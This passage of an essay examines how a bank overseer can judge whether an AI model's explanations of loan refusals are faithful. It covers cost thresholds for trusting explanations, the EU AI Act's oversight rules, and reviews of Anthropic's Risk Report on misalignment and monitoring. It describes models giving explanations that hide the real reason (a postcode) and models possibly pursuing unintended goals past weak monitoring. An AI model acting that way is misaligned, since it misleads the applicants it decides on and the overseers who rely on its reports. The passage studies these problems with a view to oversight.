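Suppose that she has two options for each refusal. She can accept the explanation and uphold the refusal, or have a colleague ignore the model and decide the application afresh. Let p be the probability that the explanation is faithful, C the cost of accepting it if it is unfaithful, and D the cost of a fresh decision, which we can assume is always correct. Accepting the explanation is cheaper when

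(1 − p) × C < D.

Suppose a fresh decision costs £50 of staff time. Accepting an unfaithful explanation does £100 of harm for a credit card, because the applicant can easily apply elsewhere, and £20,000 for a mortgage, because a family may lose a house. If an explanation has passed a check that makes p about 0.86, the expected cost of accepting it is about £14 for the card and nearly £2,900 for the mortgage. Ana should therefore accept it for the card and ask for a fresh decision on the mortgage. She should accept a mortgage explanation only if p is above 0.9975, which is higher than it was even after two good independent checks.

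The stakes affect what probability of faithfulness Ana should require before relying on the explanation, but not how likely the explanation is to be faithful.

The cost of a policy can also be high when its error rate is low. Suppose that the bank refuses 9,800 cards and 200 mortgages in a year, and has enough staff to review one of the two groups carefully:

| Policy | Mistakes on cards | Mistakes on mortgages | All mistakes | Total cost |
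|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review mortgages carefully | 490 | 2 | 492 | £89,000 |
| Review cards carefully | 98 | 10 | 108 | £209,800 |

Careful review of the cards produces less than a quarter as many mistakes but costs more than twice as much. A bank that only wanted its overseers to be right as often as possible would choose careful review, which is the wrong policy.

However, the total doesn't show whom the mistakes harm. In Ana's case, every unfaithful explanation hides a refusal that the postcode decided, so the mistakes all harm applicants from the postcodes that the model penalises. Those applicants would not be satisfied to hear that the bank had minimised its total costs, and a court might not be either. The applicant in front of Ana wants the bank to judge *this* application properly, which is close to what the people accused on statistics alone want from a court.

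The rate of rare mistakes is also hard to measure. A bank that reviews 200 mortgages a year would need 150 years without a grave mistake to be reasonably sure that such mistakes happen in fewer than one in 10,000 reviews.

Mistakes may also come all at once. If each of 10,000 explanations has an independent 1% chance of being unfaithful, the bank can expect about 100 unfaithful ones and will almost always get between 70 and 130. If instead there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes all 10,000 unfaithful, the expected number is still 100, but the bank will probably see none for decades and then 10,000 in one year. A good record is much less reassuring in the second case. The average matters even less if one mistake could be bad enough to prevent any later reviews, because there would be nothing to average it with.

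### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains elements of both approaches. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and resist automation bias, and also to watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

Nothing in this list requires Ana to know that each explanation is accurate. Understanding a system's limits is general knowledge of the kind an audit provides. Ana therefore comes closer to meeting the requirement in version B than in version A. Even if she loses knowledge by reading the audit, she becomes a better overseer by the law's standard.

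Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law normally also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The supplier's average accuracy can't replace this check on the individual case.

These duties do not apply yet. They will apply to standalone systems, such as those used for credit scoring, from December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

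One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. A system that conforms to the official standards is presumed to meet the law's requirements, so the standards will largely determine what counts as enough oversight in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the recent changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. The extra time will help overseers only if the standards specify how to test whether a system's explanations are faithful, since the article itself does not.

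### When the system can do little harm

The largest AI developers face a harder version of the bank's problem, because the mistake that worries them most could be catastrophic and may never have happened before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report bases its case on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

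Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluator METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

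Hawthorne and Stanley's distinction explains how the reviewers could agree with the conclusion and still find the evidence so weak. If a model can't cause a catastrophe whatever its goals are, then as far as catastrophe is concerned, the decision to use it doesn't depend on whether it is misaligned, and nobody has to know that it isn't. In the bank's formula, C is small enough that p hardly matters. But this reasoning holds only while capabilities stay limited, and they are growing quickly. Once a model could do great harm, the decision would depend on its goals, and the developer would need the evidence that the reviewers found missing.

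The reviewers were in a position rather like Ana's. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to judge the company's account of its own models mostly by reading it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they did not change their conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

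METR had much more access for its next review, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore be right that its models are not yet dangerous but late to notice that they are getting close.

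### Improving the surroundings

Overseers are poor at judging explanations by reading them, so making unfaithful explanations rarer may be more effective than training overseers. Vandenburgh makes a similar suggestion about attackers who tamper with a model's inputs. A hospital could look for a model that nobody can fool, but it could also keep attackers away from its records.

Photography provides a precedent. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues against the view that deepfakes will destroy knowledge from recordings. Regina Rini had suggested that videos serve as a backstop for what people say, since people are more honest when a video could expose a lie. She thinks video can't serve as a backstop if viewers have to trust whoever made it. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on other people. Digital photographs have been easy to manipulate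 for decades, but as Dominic Lopes observes, newsrooms and forensic laboratories treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Those norms keep photographs trustworthy, even though most viewers couldn't spot a good fake.

Habgood-Coote supports this with Sanford Goldberg's account of instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Her belief about the temperature is justified if those people follow suitable norms and unjustified otherwise, even when it is true. She can't blame the thermometer, but she is entitled to hold its makers to their standards.

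The norms don't have to work perfectly. People already edit videos misleadingly and show them out of context, so *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* treats deceptive deepfakes as a "quantitative downgrade" in a practice that was never wholly honest, and suggests that people can still get some justification from it. That is reasonable when cheating is occasional, but it would be too optimistic about Ana's bank, where most explanations of debt refusals are unfaithful and nobody is trying to fix this.

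An equivalent for AI explanations would have to work differently in one respect. A faked photograph usually has a faker, whom an editor can dismiss. When a model writes that debt decided a refusal and the postcode really did, there may be nobody who lied. The norms would therefore have to apply to the companies that build, sell and use the models, much as Goldberg applies them to the makers of thermometers. Reasonable ones might include the following:

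- Developers should not reward a model for explanations that merely look good to graders, since this can teach it to leave out bad reasons.
- Suppliers should publish how often explanations are faithful for each kind of task, and how they tested this.
- Banks should keep the exact version of the model and its inputs, so that an auditor can rerun a disputed decision. A picture editor can ask a photographer for the original file for the same reason.
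- Nobody should present untested text to an applicant as the reason for a decision.

Breaking these norms would also have to carry a penalty, which is possible only if somebody tests the explanations. Rini's point about backstops applies here too, because a model's explanation is a poor backstop for the model's own decisions, while there are independent grounds for trusting reruns and outside audits. Habgood-Coote adds that several imperfect sources may be able to serve as checks on one another, which would let a bank compare explanations, reruns and applicants' complaints without treating any of them as infallible.

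Better surroundings would help every overseer, including those who judge explanations no better than chance. But an overseer who depends on them may not notice when they get worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. If a safeguard at Ana's bank failed in the same way, the explanations she receives would look the same as before. The bank would find out only if someone kept rerunning a sample of refusals, even in years when there seemed to be no need.
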